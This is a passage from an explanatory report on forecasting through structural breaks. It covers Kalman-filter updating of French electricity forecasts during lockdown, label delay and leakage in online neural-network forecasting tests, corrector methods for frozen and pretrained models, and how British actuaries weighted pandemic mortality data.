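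| Daily profile | Consumer 1, load returns | Consumer 1, load stays high | Consumer 3, load returns | Consumer 3, load stays high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.86 | 2.09 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| All data so far | 0.88 | 1.82 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Last 28 days | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Whether the change lasted made almost no difference to the two faster profiles. Their errors for consumer 1 rose briefly after each jump and then came back down. For consumer 3, which has strong seasonal swings, the fixed profile was slightly better than exponential smoothing when the load returned to normal and worse when it didn't.

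### Electricity demand in lockdown

The same approach worked on a national scale in France. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, started from the kind of model that the power company EDF uses. It adds up the effects of the calendar, temperature and recent demand. Its average error, normally a little over 1%, rose to about 5% in the first weeks of lockdown.

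They kept the shape of each effect and let a Kalman filter rescale it as new data came in. A Kalman filter stores an estimate together with a variance P, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. If the estimate is a simple level and σ² is the variance of the noise, each update is

new estimate = old estimate + P/(P+σ²) × latest error

The filter then lowers P, because it has one more observation, and adds Q, the variance of the change it allows for between steps. This resembles exponential smoothing with a weight that adjusts itself. With σ² = 1, P = 0.05 and Q = 0, 87% of a level shift is still missing from the estimate after three observations. If the forecaster adds 1 to P when the break occurs, only 24% is missing.

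Obst and colleagues did this for 16 March 2020, the day before the official lockdown, because demand had already changed. The table shows average errors as a percentage of demand.

| Model | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Kalman filter, no change expected | 1.38 | 4.81 | 2.85 |
| The same, with the break date | – | 2.79 | 1.59 |
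| Kalman filter, steady change expected | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| The same, with the break date | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Weighted combination of 12 forecasts | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

Updating alone cut the error in the first month from 4.83% to 3.66%, and also supplying the break date cut it by almost as much again, to 2.73%. These errors are probably somewhat lower than they would be in practice, because the models used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts.

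A later competition tested whether models could keep up as the pandemic continued. Competitors forecast hourly demand 16 to 40 hours ahead, from 18 January to 16 February 2021, for an undisclosed place with average demand of 1.1 gigawatts. The winners, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021), applied the filter to four models in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*. Here are the average errors in megawatts.

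| Updating | Autoregression | Linear regression | Additive model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| One break on 1 March 2020, otherwise no change | 27.9 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| Steady change, estimated from data before 2020 | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| Faster steady change, set with data from 2020 | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Speed of change learned along the way | 14.4 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |

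Treating the pandemic as a single break had worked well in France for 12 weeks. Ten months later, it made three of the four models worse than no updating and more than doubled the neural network's error. This is probably because demand kept changing as restrictions came and went, while the single-break setting gives all the data since March 2020 equal weight. Allowing for continual change was far safer, and the version in the last row did nearly as well as the best one without needing a break date or a preset speed.

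The autoregression hardly gained from updating because it already forecasts from the latest demand. Even the versions without updating added a correction based on the last 24 hours of errors, which helps explain why some did fairly well.

De Vilmarest and Goude also tried to improve on their own system by changing how they combined the forecasts every few days, often because one model had done well in the past week or two. Their final error was 10.84 megawatts, but it would have been 10.51 if they had kept the original combination.

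### What outside information adds

Obst and colleagues took the break date in the French test from the news, not from a detector. Italy had locked down a week earlier, so they also measured how the coefficients of an Italian model had changed and applied the same changes, rescaled, to the French model. On the first two days of the French lockdown, this gave a root mean squared error of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the fixed model and 2,674 for the best Kalman filter.

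The precedent soon became misleading because demand recovered faster in Italy than in France. From mid-April, the forecasts based on Italy had an average error of 6.09%, about twice that of the fixed model. As with the financial crisis in the earlier GDP forecasts, the precedent helped predict the fall but not the recovery.

Another piece of outside knowledge was that weekdays under lockdown looked like Saturdays. A model that treated every day as a Saturday did badly by itself, with an error of 6.09% in the first month. But it forecast too low while the others forecast too high, so including it cut the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54%. After mid-April, including it made the combination slightly worse.

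Forecasters can also measure behaviour directly with mobility data, which record how much people move around and often come from their phones. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) used such data to correct existing electricity models, which reduced forecast errors during lockdown by about 25% to 40%. Mobility was a better guide to demand than electricity prices or confirmed cases were. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) reports a larger gain, with errors less than a third of those of conventional methods in some US and European regions. It pooled data from several regions because each had only a short record of the pandemic.

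A forecaster who uses mobility as an input also has to predict it. This is easy for tomorrow, but for next year it is about as hard as forecasting demand itself, so the 2020 study projected demand's recovery under several mobility scenarios instead of making one forecast. *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (2023) also notes that mobility records are sparse, uneven and hard to obtain for a wide range of places.

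The cause of a change is often the most useful information for judging whether it will last. In the example of the shop whose sales fell by a fifth, suppose that passing shocks last ten months on average. If the owner starts from even odds, three more months of low sales raise the probability of a permanent change only to 58%. If the owner knows that the cause is roadworks and starts from 5%, the same three months raise the probability to 7%. If a competitor has opened next door and the owner starts from 90%, it rises to 93%. Here, learning the cause changes the estimate far more than waiting for another quarter of data.

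Knowing what caused a change is less helpful when the effects can outlast the cause. Melbourne's pedestrians stayed away after the first lockdown ended. US air travel and public transit both collapsed in 2020, but only air travel has fully recovered.

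## Does updating at every step still help when outcomes arrive late?

Some neural networks keep training while they are in use, often after every new observation. Label delay matters a great deal for them because conditions may have changed again by the time the outcomes arrive. Many early tests of these networks ignored the delay and reported large gains from updating. In tests that enforce the delay, the gains are usually smaller, and on some data updating makes the forecasts worse.

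### Why a 24-step forecast takes 24 steps to score

Suppose a network forecasts the next 24 hours of electricity demand and issues a new forecast every hour. The first outcome for each forecast arrives after one hour, but the last takes 24.

| Hour | New forecast covers | Latest forecast with all 24 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Hours 101 to 124 | Issued at hour 76 |
| 101 | Hours 102 to 125 | Issued at hour 77 |
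| 124 | Hours 125 to 148 | Issued at hour 100 |

By hour 100, some outcomes of more recent forecasts have arrived too, such as 12 of the 24 for the forecast made at hour 88. Some methods learn from these partial results, but the standard training step for a network that predicts all 24 values at once needs all 24 outcomes. The wait can also be longer than 24 hours, because companies often have to collect and check meter readings before using them.

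In many earlier tests, researchers updated the network using outcomes that would not yet have been known, a mistake called leakage. At hour 100, for example, they updated it on its forecast from hour 99, which covered hours 100 to 123. Only the outcome for hour 100 was available by then, and the network was about to forecast the other 23 hours, plus hour 124. *Training on the Future* (Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini, 2026) traces this mistake to test designs descended from FSNet, a network from 2023. *Addressing Concept Shift in Online Time Series Forecasting* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early call for tests with delayed feedback.

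In *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, Zhao and Shen (2025) measured the effect of leakage by updating three networks with and without it on five standard datasets, which cover two electricity transformers (ETTh2, hourly, and ETTm1, every 15 minutes), weather, electricity consumption and road traffic. Without leakage, the mean squared errors were 107% higher on average, and the ranking of the networks changed. For forecasts 24 steps ahead on ETTm1, OneNet, which combines two networks and adjusts their weights as errors come in, had the lowest error of the three with leakage (0.17) and the highest without it (1.34). PatchTST, which has no special design for updating, went from 0.25 to 0.46 and became the best.

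Zhao and Shen attribute the gap to concept drift during the delay. Drift is probably part of the reason, but a network that has already trained on 23 of the next 24 values would have an advantage even in a series that never drifts.

### How much a late error is worth

Whether an old error improves a new forecast depends on how long errors persist. Suppose a frozen model's errors have a constant variance, and each hour's error is 0.97 times the previous one plus noise. Two errors that are d hours apart then have a correlation ρ of 0.97ᵈ. If the forecaster corrects each forecast by a share k of the error from d hours earlier, the mean squared error changes by a factor of

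1 − 2kρ + k²

which is smallest when k = ρ. The table shows this factor, so numbers above 1 mean that the correction does harm.

| Delay | Correlation with the old error | Correct by all of it | Correct by half of it | Correct by the best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 24 hours | 0.48 | 1.04 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 48 hours | 0.23 | 1.54 | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| 96 hours | 0.05 | 1.89 | 1.20 | 1.00 |

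In a test that made each error available after one hour, the full correction would show a 94% improvement. With a realistic delay of 24 hours, the same correction makes the forecasts slightly worse. The forecaster can avoid this harm by correcting less as the delay grows, but then the correction also helps less. Fentazi and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that as outcomes arrived later, the best learning rate fell and the best forgetting factor moved closer to 1.

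After a lasting shift in level, a one-day delay adds only one day of bad forecasts. A delay does the most harm when a temporary shock lasts about as long as the delay, as in the earlier example of a three-month shock.

### Networks designed to keep learning

According to Zhang and colleagues, a high learning rate lets a network adapt quickly but makes it oversensitive to noise, while a low one makes it adapt too slowly after a large change. FSNet is designed to address this dilemma. Ordinary training steps change the network gradually, while small adapters in each layer use recent training signals to adjust more quickly. It also has a memory for patterns that appeared earlier.

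They propose making small updates most of the time and training the network fully when a detector finds that errors have risen significantly. The detector compares the average of the latest errors with the average since its last reset. The full training uses both recent and older data. They add random noise to the older data so that it covers the new conditions better. In their tests with delayed feedback, this cut FSNet's squared error by a third.

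These methods learn only from forecasts whose outcomes have arrived. Zhao and Shen's method, PROCEED, also uses the newest inputs, which are available at once. At each step it works as follows:

1. Update the network on the latest fully scored case, which is 24 steps old if the horizon is 24.
2. Convert that case and the present input into two short lists of numbers, and subtract one list from the other. The difference is an estimate of how conditions have drifted since the old case.
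3. Feed the difference into a second, smaller network, which turns it into factors that scale the parameters of the forecasting network.
4. Make the forecast, then undo the scaling.

Zhao and Shen trained the second network on historical cases in shuffled order so that it would learn from many kinds of drift. The network can help with conditions that have never occurred, if the change from old to new resembles some earlier change.

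The PROCEED experiments covered 45 combinations of network, dataset and horizon. Even with the delay enforced, plain updating, with one training step on the latest scored case, beat the same network without updates in 42 of the 45. PROCEED reduced the error further in most cases, and its average improvement over other updating methods was 10.9%. The gains varied widely. For PatchTST, plain updating reduced the error by 27% on ETTh2 at 24 steps but by less than 2% on the traffic data at any horizon. The networks had trained on only the first 20% of each dataset, so part of the gain may come from completing their training. One network's error on electricity consumption fell from 58 to 6 with plain updating, which suggests that it hardly worked before.

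PROCEED averages across all the series in a dataset before it compares past and present, which can hide changes that affect only some of them. In *Unmix Drift*, a conference paper released early, in November 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues (2027) instead split each case into two learned components and compare them separately. They then combine the differences, giving more weight to the component that has changed more. Their method had a lower error than PROCEED in 44 of 45 settings, by 2.7% on average. However, they compared it with their own rerun of PROCEED, which often did worse than Zhao and Shen had reported. Against Zhao and Shen's published figures, Unmix Drift had a lower error in only 28 of the 45 settings, so it is unclear how much it improves on PROCEED.

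*Learning to Extrapolate and Adjust* (2025) separates drift by how long it lasts. Macro-drift is stable, long-term change, such as traffic at a crossroads that grows month after month. Micro-drift is sudden and short-lived, such as a surge on a rainy day. The paper's method, LEAF, handles them in separate stages. For macro-drift, it finds the parameters that would have worked best in each of the last few periods and extrapolates them to the next. For micro-drift, it adjusts the parameters to each new input. The real forecast error isn't available yet at that point, so LEAF uses a substitute learned from past data.

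Extrapolation makes sense when a trend continues, because even the best model for last month would then be slightly out of date. After a passing shock, though, it could make carry-over worse. If the best parameters moved in one direction during three months of lockdown, the method might project that movement into the recovery. A structural break is both sudden and lasting, so it fits neither category well.

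### Small correctors around a frozen model

A more cautious approach is to freeze the trained network and train only a small corrector around it. This is a form of test-time adaptation, which means adjusting a model while it is in use. Fentazi and colleagues examined four such methods from 2025 and 2026.

| Method | What it adjusts |
|---|---|
| TAFAS | The network's inputs and outputs, using both complete and partial outcomes |
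| PETSA | The same, with fewer parameters and a different training objective |
| COSA | Only the outputs, taking recent context into account |
| DynaTTA | The inputs, with an update strength that depends on how far the incoming data have shifted |

All four learn by gradient descent, which means taking small steps in the direction that reduces the error. The size of the steps depends on a learning rate that someone has to choose. Recursive least squares, a standard method from signal processing, needs no learning rate. It updates a linear regression after each observation without fitting it again from the start:

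g = Px / (λ + xᵀPx)

new w = w + g(y − wᵀx)

new P = (P − gxᵀP) / λ

x contains the inputs, such as the frozen model's forecast, w contains their weights, y is the outcome, and λ is the forgetting factor. P measures how uncertain the weights are, like the variance in a Kalman filter, and g determines how far the latest error moves each weight. Dividing by λ stops P from shrinking to zero, so the weights can keep changing.

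Suppose the frozen forecast is the only input, its weight starts at 1, P is 0.01 and λ is 0.9. The model forecasts 10 and the outcome is 8. One update gives

g = 0.1 / (0.9 + 1) = 0.053

new w = 1 + 0.053 × (8 − 10) = 0.895

new P = (0.01 − 0.053 × 10 × 0.01) / 0.9 = 0.0053

The next time the model forecasts 10, the corrected forecast will be 8.9, so this first update removes 53% of the error. If the same forecast and outcome repeat, the second update removes 37% of the remaining error, and the share removed by each update eventually settles at 1 − λ, or 10%, as in exponential smoothing. With a 24-step delay, the arithmetic is the same, but the update uses a forecast from 24 steps ago, and every forecast since then has used the old weight.

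Forgetting can also make the method unstable. If an input hardly varies for a long time, P grows with every division by λ, and the next update may be far too large. Fentazi and colleagues therefore cap P. They also run six filters with forgetting factors from 0.99 to 1 and take the median of the six forecasts and the frozen model's forecast.

The method uses the median of the filters' forecasts because picking the filter with the lowest past error worked badly when outcomes were delayed. When a filter begins to fail, its errors take at least 24 steps to arrive, and the forecaster keeps using it until then. On the weather data, this selection gave a squared error of 10.5, compared with 1.4 for the frozen model. Taking the median requires no feedback, but it fails when most of the filters are wrong in the same direction.

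### Four published methods with the delay enforced

In their October 2026 audit, Fentazi and colleagues ran the four published methods from a public code release and changed the code so that outcomes arrived only after 24, 48 or 96 steps. Each method corrected a frozen PatchTST network that forecast 24 steps ahead. They also tested their median of filters and a corrector modelled on ELF, a 2025 method. ELF fits a linear forecasting model alongside the frozen network and averages the two forecasts, giving more weight to the one with smaller past errors.

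The table shows mean squared errors on rescaled data with the shortest possible delay of 24 steps. Errors are comparable only within a column.

| Forecast | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 1.52 | 1.37 | 0.655 | 4.76 | 0.413 |
| TAFAS | 1.40 | 1.39 | 0.656 | 4.81 | 0.412 |
| COSA | 1.02 | 1.73 | 0.648 | 5.52 | 0.412 |
| PETSA | 1.50 | 1.44 | 0.787 | 6.62 | 0.460 |
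| DynaTTA | 0.62 | 1.49 | 0.697 | 5.46 | – |
| Median of filters | 0.66 | 1.51 | 0.624 | 4.76 | 0.410 |
| ELF-style corrector | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.610 | – | – |
| Latest value | 1.80 | 1.12 | 1.043 | 71.84 | 2.574 |
| Value from a day earlier | 0.96 | 1.48 | 1.768 | 6.46 | 0.783 |

On ETTm1, the only dataset where adaptation clearly worked, all four published methods reduced the error, though PETSA's gain was tiny and statistically significant for only one of three trained networks. DynaTTA cut the error by 60% and was the only published method to beat the median of filters. It did so by 7%, but each update took about 2,500 times as long, and the two tied at longer delays. The ELF-style corrector beat all four methods at every delay. Its linear model alone, without the neural network, gave the best forecast, with an error of 0.51.

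On the other four datasets, the largest significant improvement by any published method was 0.5%, for TAFAS on the traffic data. With longer delays, TAFAS was significantly worse than the frozen network on that data. At the shortest delay, at least one published method significantly raised the error on each of these datasets. All four published methods did so on the electricity data, where PETSA raised the error by 39%.

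Longer delays did the most damage on ETTh2, which drifts strongly. At 96 steps, COSA's squared error was 0.72 to 0.80 higher than the frozen network's, DynaTTA's was 0.21 higher, and PETSA's was 0.10 higher. The median of filters raised the error by 0.33 to 0.44. The ELF-style corrector, however, shifted weight back to the frozen network as its linear model got worse, and at 96 steps it was about as accurate as the frozen network.

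The poor quality of the frozen network may explain part of the success on ETTm1, where repeating the value from a day earlier was much more accurate. But on ETTh2 the frozen network also lost to a simple method, repeating the latest value, and the published methods still didn't help. The shorter delay on ETTm1 may also have helped, since 24 steps at 15-minute intervals take six hours, compared with a full day on ETTh2. But that can't be the whole explanation either, because 24 steps of the weather data take only four hours.

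Less feedback sometimes improved accuracy. COSA's error on ETTm1 fell from 1.02 to 0.90 when the delay increased from 24 to 48 steps. The longer delay stopped COSA from updating on partly scored forecasts, and those updates seem to have raised the error overall.

Fentazi and colleagues used 25% of each series for training, 5% for validation and 70% for testing, an unusual split that gives a long test period but little training data. Their internal tests compared simple correctors on networks they had trained themselves, and some of these networks were useless when frozen. PatchTST's error on the electricity data was 120, compared with 6.5 for repeating the value from a day earlier. They tested the published methods only on networks trained on the same split with the recipe in the public release. With that recipe, the same type of network had an error of 4.8, and how the network was trained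 mattered more than any method of updating it.

### A more favourable result

In *How Evaluation Choices Shape the Measured Benefit of Online Adaptation* (Keio University, September 2026), Fujimoto and Nishi found that updating usually helps. They used four transformer datasets, a set of building sensors and a set of building energy meters, and enforced the delay in their main tests. They measured the benefit of updating as the percentage reduction in squared error compared with the same model without updates.

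In a separate check, leakage raised the measured benefit of updating by 11 to 40 percentage points. On ETTh2, leakage made updating PatchTST appear to reduce the error by 24%, but updating increased the error by 16% when outcomes were delayed.

The benefit also depended on how long the model had trained before the test began. The table shows the average benefit for three amounts of training. The middle column uses the amount that minimized test error for the model without updates, which Fujimoto and Nishi could identify only after the test. DLinear is a simple linear model.

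| Data and model | 50 training steps | Best amount of training | 50,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (ETTm2), DLinear | 21% | −0.2% | 5% |
| Transformer (ETTm2), PatchTST | 29% | 9% | 31% |
| Building sensors, DLinear | 33% | 7% | 8% |
| Building sensors, PatchTST | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| Energy meters, DLinear | 18% | 5% | 6% |
| Energy meters, PatchTST | 21% | 12% | 24% |

After only 50 training steps, the model has barely learned anything, so updating helps by finishing its training. After 50,000, it has overfitted the old data, and updating partly corrects this. Even within the more realistic range of 1,000 to 20,000 steps, the benefit of updating varied by 3 to 19 percentage points. To avoid having the result depend on an arbitrary number of steps, Fujimoto and Nishi stopped training when the error on the latest 20% of the pre-test data stopped improving.

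They used the same held-out data to choose the learning rate. They ran the updating on those data with each of ten candidate rates, then used the rate with the lowest error throughout the test. They tried this on 360 combinations of dataset, model, horizon, input length and random seed. With Adam, a widely used training algorithm, and a common default rate of 0.001, updating did worse than leaving the model alone in 174 combinations. With rates chosen on the held-out data, it did worse in only four, by at most 1.3%. In hindsight, a single rate of 0.0001 would also have worked well, with an average benefit of 15% and harm in only two combinations.

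Tuning explains much of the difference between the two studies. Fentazi and colleagues used a public code release that had no settings tuned to each dataset. Without tuning, Fujimoto and Nishi's results look much more like the audit's, with harm in almost half the cells. Gradient descent was also sensitive to its settings in the audit's internal tests. Of the twelve versions tried on each dataset and network, between three and eleven failed, with errors that grew without limit. The best version, chosen in hindsight, usually beat the frozen network.

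Fujimoto and Nishi also updated less often. They made one forecast per horizon, scored all of it, and updated the model before making the next. With hourly data and a 24-step horizon, that means one update a day, whereas the audit made a new forecast every hour. When they switched to forecasting and updating at every step with delayed outcomes, the benefit fell by 8 to 23 percentage points in the four settings they tried. On ETTh2, which is in both studies, they found that updating at every step harmed PatchTST, as the audit did. They also updated the whole model in the 360 cells, whereas the audited methods trained only small correctors.

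A rate that worked in rehearsal may be too high after a large change, because the held-out period can be calmer than the one that follows. Fujimoto and Nishi did not train on the held-out data, so their models for the hourly and 15-minute series were about 73 days out of date when the test began. A frozen model that had trained on those 73 days might have been harder to beat.

### Is every step necessary?

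*Black-Mamba* (Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta, 2026) compared a frozen network with the same network updated either at every step or only when evidence of a change had built up. Like CUSUM, the method keeps a running total based on forecast errors and updates the network when the total passes a threshold, but the total shrinks by a fixed percentage at each step, so the effect of a single bad forecast soon fades.

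On artificial series with strong drift and a one-step horizon, both ways of updating helped a great deal. Updating at every step cut squared error by 73% when the drift was gradual. Across all the artificial series, updating on evidence achieved 98.9% of the improvement with about half as many updates. On eight real datasets, with horizons of 96 to 720 steps, updating made almost no difference. For seven of them, the average errors of all three versions matched to three decimal places.

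In the artificial series, drift was strong and outcomes arrived at the next step, so the comparison can't show which of the two made updating so effective. Soriano and colleagues found substantial drift in only two of the real datasets, exchange rates and road traffic. For exchange rates 720 steps ahead, updating at every step gave a squared error 1.8% higher than updating on evidence, though the difference was only borderline significant. If most standard datasets hardly drift, tests on them mainly measure whether updating does harm.

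### Pretrained models that nobody updates

Since 2024, several companies have released forecasting models that they trained on large collections of series from many fields. Users can apply these models to a new series without any training. The models can still adapt to some changes while frozen, because they rescale each stretch of recent data before they forecast. They subtract the average, divide by the standard deviation, make the forecast and then reverse both steps. If f is such a model and x its recent data, then for any positive a and any b

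f(ax + b) = a·f(x) + b

If traffic at every sensor doubles, the forecasts double too, and if it rises by 50 vehicles, the forecasts rise by 50 and their errors stay the same. This works once all the recent data come from the new level. Just after a break, the recent data mix the old and new levels, which was the difficult case for the neural network in Nixtla's tests.

In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested two pretrained models, Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM, in November 2026 on traffic data from Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and San Diego. They compared weekdays with weekends, rush hours with quieter times, and one group of sensors with another. They measured the severity of each shift by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance readings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

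In seven of the nine comparisons, the shift didn't increase the models' average absolute error. The most severe shifts, from rush hour to quieter times, reduced it by 28% to 55%, partly because absolute errors tend to be smaller when there is less traffic. But in San Diego, Chronos-2's percentage error was 63% higher at quieter times. The count of seven depends on how Bishi and colleagues grouped the sensors. With other groupings, it was six.

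The worst failure over time was San Diego at weekends, where the error rose by 29% for Chronos-2 and 8% for TimesFM, although this was the mildest of the city's three shifts by the severity measure. Nearly all the increase was on Saturdays, when Chronos-2's error was 67% higher than on weekdays, compared with 2% higher on Sundays. Rescaling can correct for less traffic but not for a different daily pattern. The models probably did worse on Saturdays because they received only the last 128 hours of data, which didn't include an earlier weekend. On Sundays, the data included Saturday.

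Bishi and colleagues then tried to fix the failure with test-time adaptation. Their adapter took one training step on each stretch of recent data, without using any future outcomes. They had prepared it on weekdays, where it reduced the training loss by 13%. At weekends it raised Chronos-2's average error from 26.1 to 27.8 vehicles per 15 minutes. A simple historical average had an error of 21.6, and a network trained on data that included weekends reached 16.2. Using Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average at weekends beat both frozen models over the whole test period. Choosing the model by the day of the week helped more here than updating, because the day is known in advance.

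Small correctors with access to past outcomes have done better. *Learning the Context of Errors* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called ORCA, for pretrained models that users can't retrain because they can reach them only through a paid online service. ORCA is a linear model that predicts the pretrained model's error from the recent data and the forecast. It trains once per horizon, only on forecasts whose outcomes have all arrived, and recent errors determine how much of its correction to apply.

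Dai and colleagues tested it with five pretrained models on eight datasets. It reduced the squared error in 90% of the 40 model-dataset combinations, by 6.3% on average, and the largest increase was 3.3%. As in the audit, the results for ETTm1 and ETTh2 differed sharply, with an average reduction of 10.1% on ETTm1 and 0.3% on ETTh2.

ORCA's results depended heavily on its inputs. On six of the datasets, the version that used the recent data and the forecast reduced the error by 6.5%. A version that used only past errors increased it by 0.7%, and adding past errors to the first version shrank the reduction to 6.1%. With horizons of 30 to 336 steps, the past errors were old by the time they arrived, while the recent data and the forecast were up to date.

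It is hard to tell how well these results apply to new data. Public training collections for pretrained models contain some standard test datasets, including two of the three that Bishi and colleagues used. The training data for Chronos-2 and TimesFM are not public. Dai and colleagues leave abrupt structural changes to future work, so ORCA has no results yet for a break like the one in 2020.

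## How far ahead: recent data against long-run trends

Most of the neural networks in those tests forecast hours or days ahead, but pension funds and life insurers have to forecast death rates decades ahead. The newest data can improve a forecast for next year and still ruin one for twenty years from now, because extending a trend multiplies any error in its slope by the number of years.

### One unusual year in a fitted line

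Suppose a forecaster fits a straight line by least squares to w yearly values and extends it h years ahead. A shock that moves the final value by s shifts the average by s/w and tilts the line.

To find the slope, least squares multiplies each value by its year's distance from the middle of the window, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the squared distances. The final year is (w−1)/2 years after the middle, and the squared distances add up to w(w²−1)/12. The slope therefore changes by

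s × (w−1)/2 ÷ [w(w²−1)/12] = 6s/(w(w+1))

The line passes through the average value at the middle of the window, and the forecast year is h+(w−1)/2 years after that point. In total, the forecast moves by

s(1/w + 6(h+(w−1)/2)/(w(w+1)))

A shock of size s changes a forecast 20 years ahead by 4.6s with five years of data and by about 0.26s with thirty. The table shows this change as a multiple of s.

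| Data used for the line | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 5 years | 0.80 | 1.60 | 4.60 |
| Last 10 years | 0.40 | 0.62 | 1.44 |
| Last 30 years | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The correct forecast is 0 if the shock passes and 1 if it shifts the level lastingly. The five-year line is a good choice one year ahead for a forecaster who expects the shift to last, but twenty years ahead it is badly wrong in both cases.

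Refitting the trend line every year makes the long-range forecast unstable. As a shock of size s moves from the last place in a five-year window to the first, its effect on the forecast 20 years ahead goes from 4.6s to 2.4s, 0.2s, −2.0s and −4.2s. A positive shock therefore makes the forecast far too high in the year it occurs and almost as far too low four years later. A shock shifts a short-window average in the same direction for as long as it stays in the window.

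### Where the forecast starts

A random walk with drift starts from the latest value and adds the average yearly change. The yearly changes in a window add up to the last value minus the first, so a shock of s in the final year raises the average change by s/(w−1). The forecast moves by

s(1 + h/(w−1))

With 30 years of data and a 20-year horizon, this is s(1 + 20/29), or about 1.7s, more than six times the effect on a line fitted to the same data. The slope contributes about 0.7s of this. The starting value contributes the other 1.0s, which a longer history would not reduce.

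A forecaster who protects the slope by estimating it over a long window can therefore still carry the whole shock forward by starting the forecast from the latest value. Starting from the fitted line avoids this but misses most of a lasting shift. The next table shows how far off forecasts 20 years ahead would be if death rates were 12% above their trend in the final year. The methods use the logarithms of death rates, as mortality models usually do.

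| Method | Error if the shock passes | Error if the shift lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Line through the last 5 years | +68% | +50% |
| Line through the last 30 years | +3% | −8% |
| Random walk with drift, 30 years | +21% | +8% |
| Latest value, with the slope from earlier years | +12% | 0% |
| Line through earlier years only | 0% | −11% |

Changing the slope in response to the unusual year is a mistake in both columns. The forecaster has to decide only how much of the 12% belongs in the starting level. A new slope would be justified if the trend had changed, but a single year is almost no evidence of that.

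### The Lee-Carter model

Many mortality projections use a random walk with drift. Clark (2026), in *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space*, traces the dominant approach to a model that Lee and Carter published in 1992. It describes the death rate m at age x in year t as

log mₓₜ = aₓ + bₓkₜ + error

where aₓ is the usual level at that age, kₜ is an index of mortality in that year, and bₓ measures how strongly the rate at that age responds to the index. A forecaster uses it as follows:

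1. Arrange the death rates by age and year and take logarithms.
2. Average the logarithms at each age over all years, which gives aₓ, and subtract the averages.
3. Find the single yearly index and the set of age responses that together best reproduce what remains. A standard matrix method, the singular value decomposition, does this.
4. Forecast the index, typically as a random walk with drift.
5. Multiply the forecast index by each bₓ, add aₓ and undo the logarithms.

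The model reduces death rates at a hundred or so ages to one index, which makes forecasting simple but means that errors in the index affect every age. If the data end in a pandemic year, the forecast index starts too high and its downward drift is too weak. The model also assumes that each age's response to the index stays fixed, so it can't represent a period in which death rates fall among pensioners and rise among younger adults.

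### How British actuaries treated the pandemic

The Continuous Mortality Investigation (CMI), part of the UK's professional body for actuaries, publishes a projection model that British pension schemes and insurers use widely. It updates the model each year with new data for England and Wales. The model smooths about 40 years of death rates and estimates how fast they are now falling at each age. It then blends that rate of decline into a long-term rate, which users must choose. The CMI's own illustrations use 1.5% a year.

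*CMI projections model post-pandemic* (Daneel, 2024), by the chair of the committee responsible for the model, explains how the committee handled the 2020 data. Treating 2020 as an ordinary year would have led the model to project higher mortality and an excessive fall in life expectancy. Nobody knew whether 2020 was a one-year blip or the start of a change that would last many years, so the committee decided to wait and see. It added a weight for each year's data and set the weight for 2020 to zero, much as some economists dropped the extreme months from their models.

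Each edition is named after its last year of data. The table shows the standard version of each, and the life expectancy figures for the 2024 and 2025 editions are for people aged 65.

| Edition | Treatment of the pandemic and later years | Change in projected life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | No weight on 2020 | – |
| 2021 | No weight on 2020 or 2021 | – |
| 2022 | 25% weight on 2022 | About half a year lower |
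| 2023 | 15% weight on 2022 and 2023 | Slightly lower |
| 2024 | Full weight on every year, with a separate term for the pandemic | Three months higher for men, two weeks for women |
| 2025 | Same method as in 2024 | Eight weeks higher for men, six for women |

The trade press reported the fall in the 2022 edition, including in Actuarial Post's *CMI Model shows half year drop in cohort life expectancy*. Mortality in 2022 was still 6% above its 2019 level, and the committee thought this might be a sign of future mortality. Daneel describes the 25% weight as a subjective choice that reflected the committee's views and its impression of the industry's. Like the weights in the earlier examples, it was a rough judgment about whether the change would last, although a year's weight in fitting a smoothed model differs from its weight in the forecast.

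The committee had meant to return to full weights over several years, but in the next edition it lowered the weight on 2022 instead. Daneel reported that raising the weights to 20% would have increased projected mortality, even if mortality fell by 3% in 2024. This is probably because mortality was falling but still above its pre-pandemic trend, so giving the new data more weight would have raised the projection.

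### A shock that halves every year

The 2024 edition of the CMI model replaced the weights with an overlay, an extra term for pandemic mortality that starts in 2020 and halves every year. The model projects only the remaining mortality. Barnett Waddingham's *Losing weights planned changes to the CMI model* puts the overlay at about 12% of underlying mortality in 2020, 6% in 2021 and less than 1% by 2024.

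Users can change the half-life, the time the overlay takes to halve. In *CMI proposes significant changes to the CMI Model*, the IFoA, the actuaries' professional body, expected users to find the half-life more intuitive than weights because it has a real-world meaning. The CMI slightly preferred a half-life of one year but also considered nine months reasonable.

The next table illustrates the difference with rounded all-age mortality from the CMI, where 100 is the 2015 to 2019 average. Underlying mortality is mortality divided by 1 plus the overlay. Both versions start from an overlay of 12%, whereas the real model estimates the overlay's size and smooths the results.

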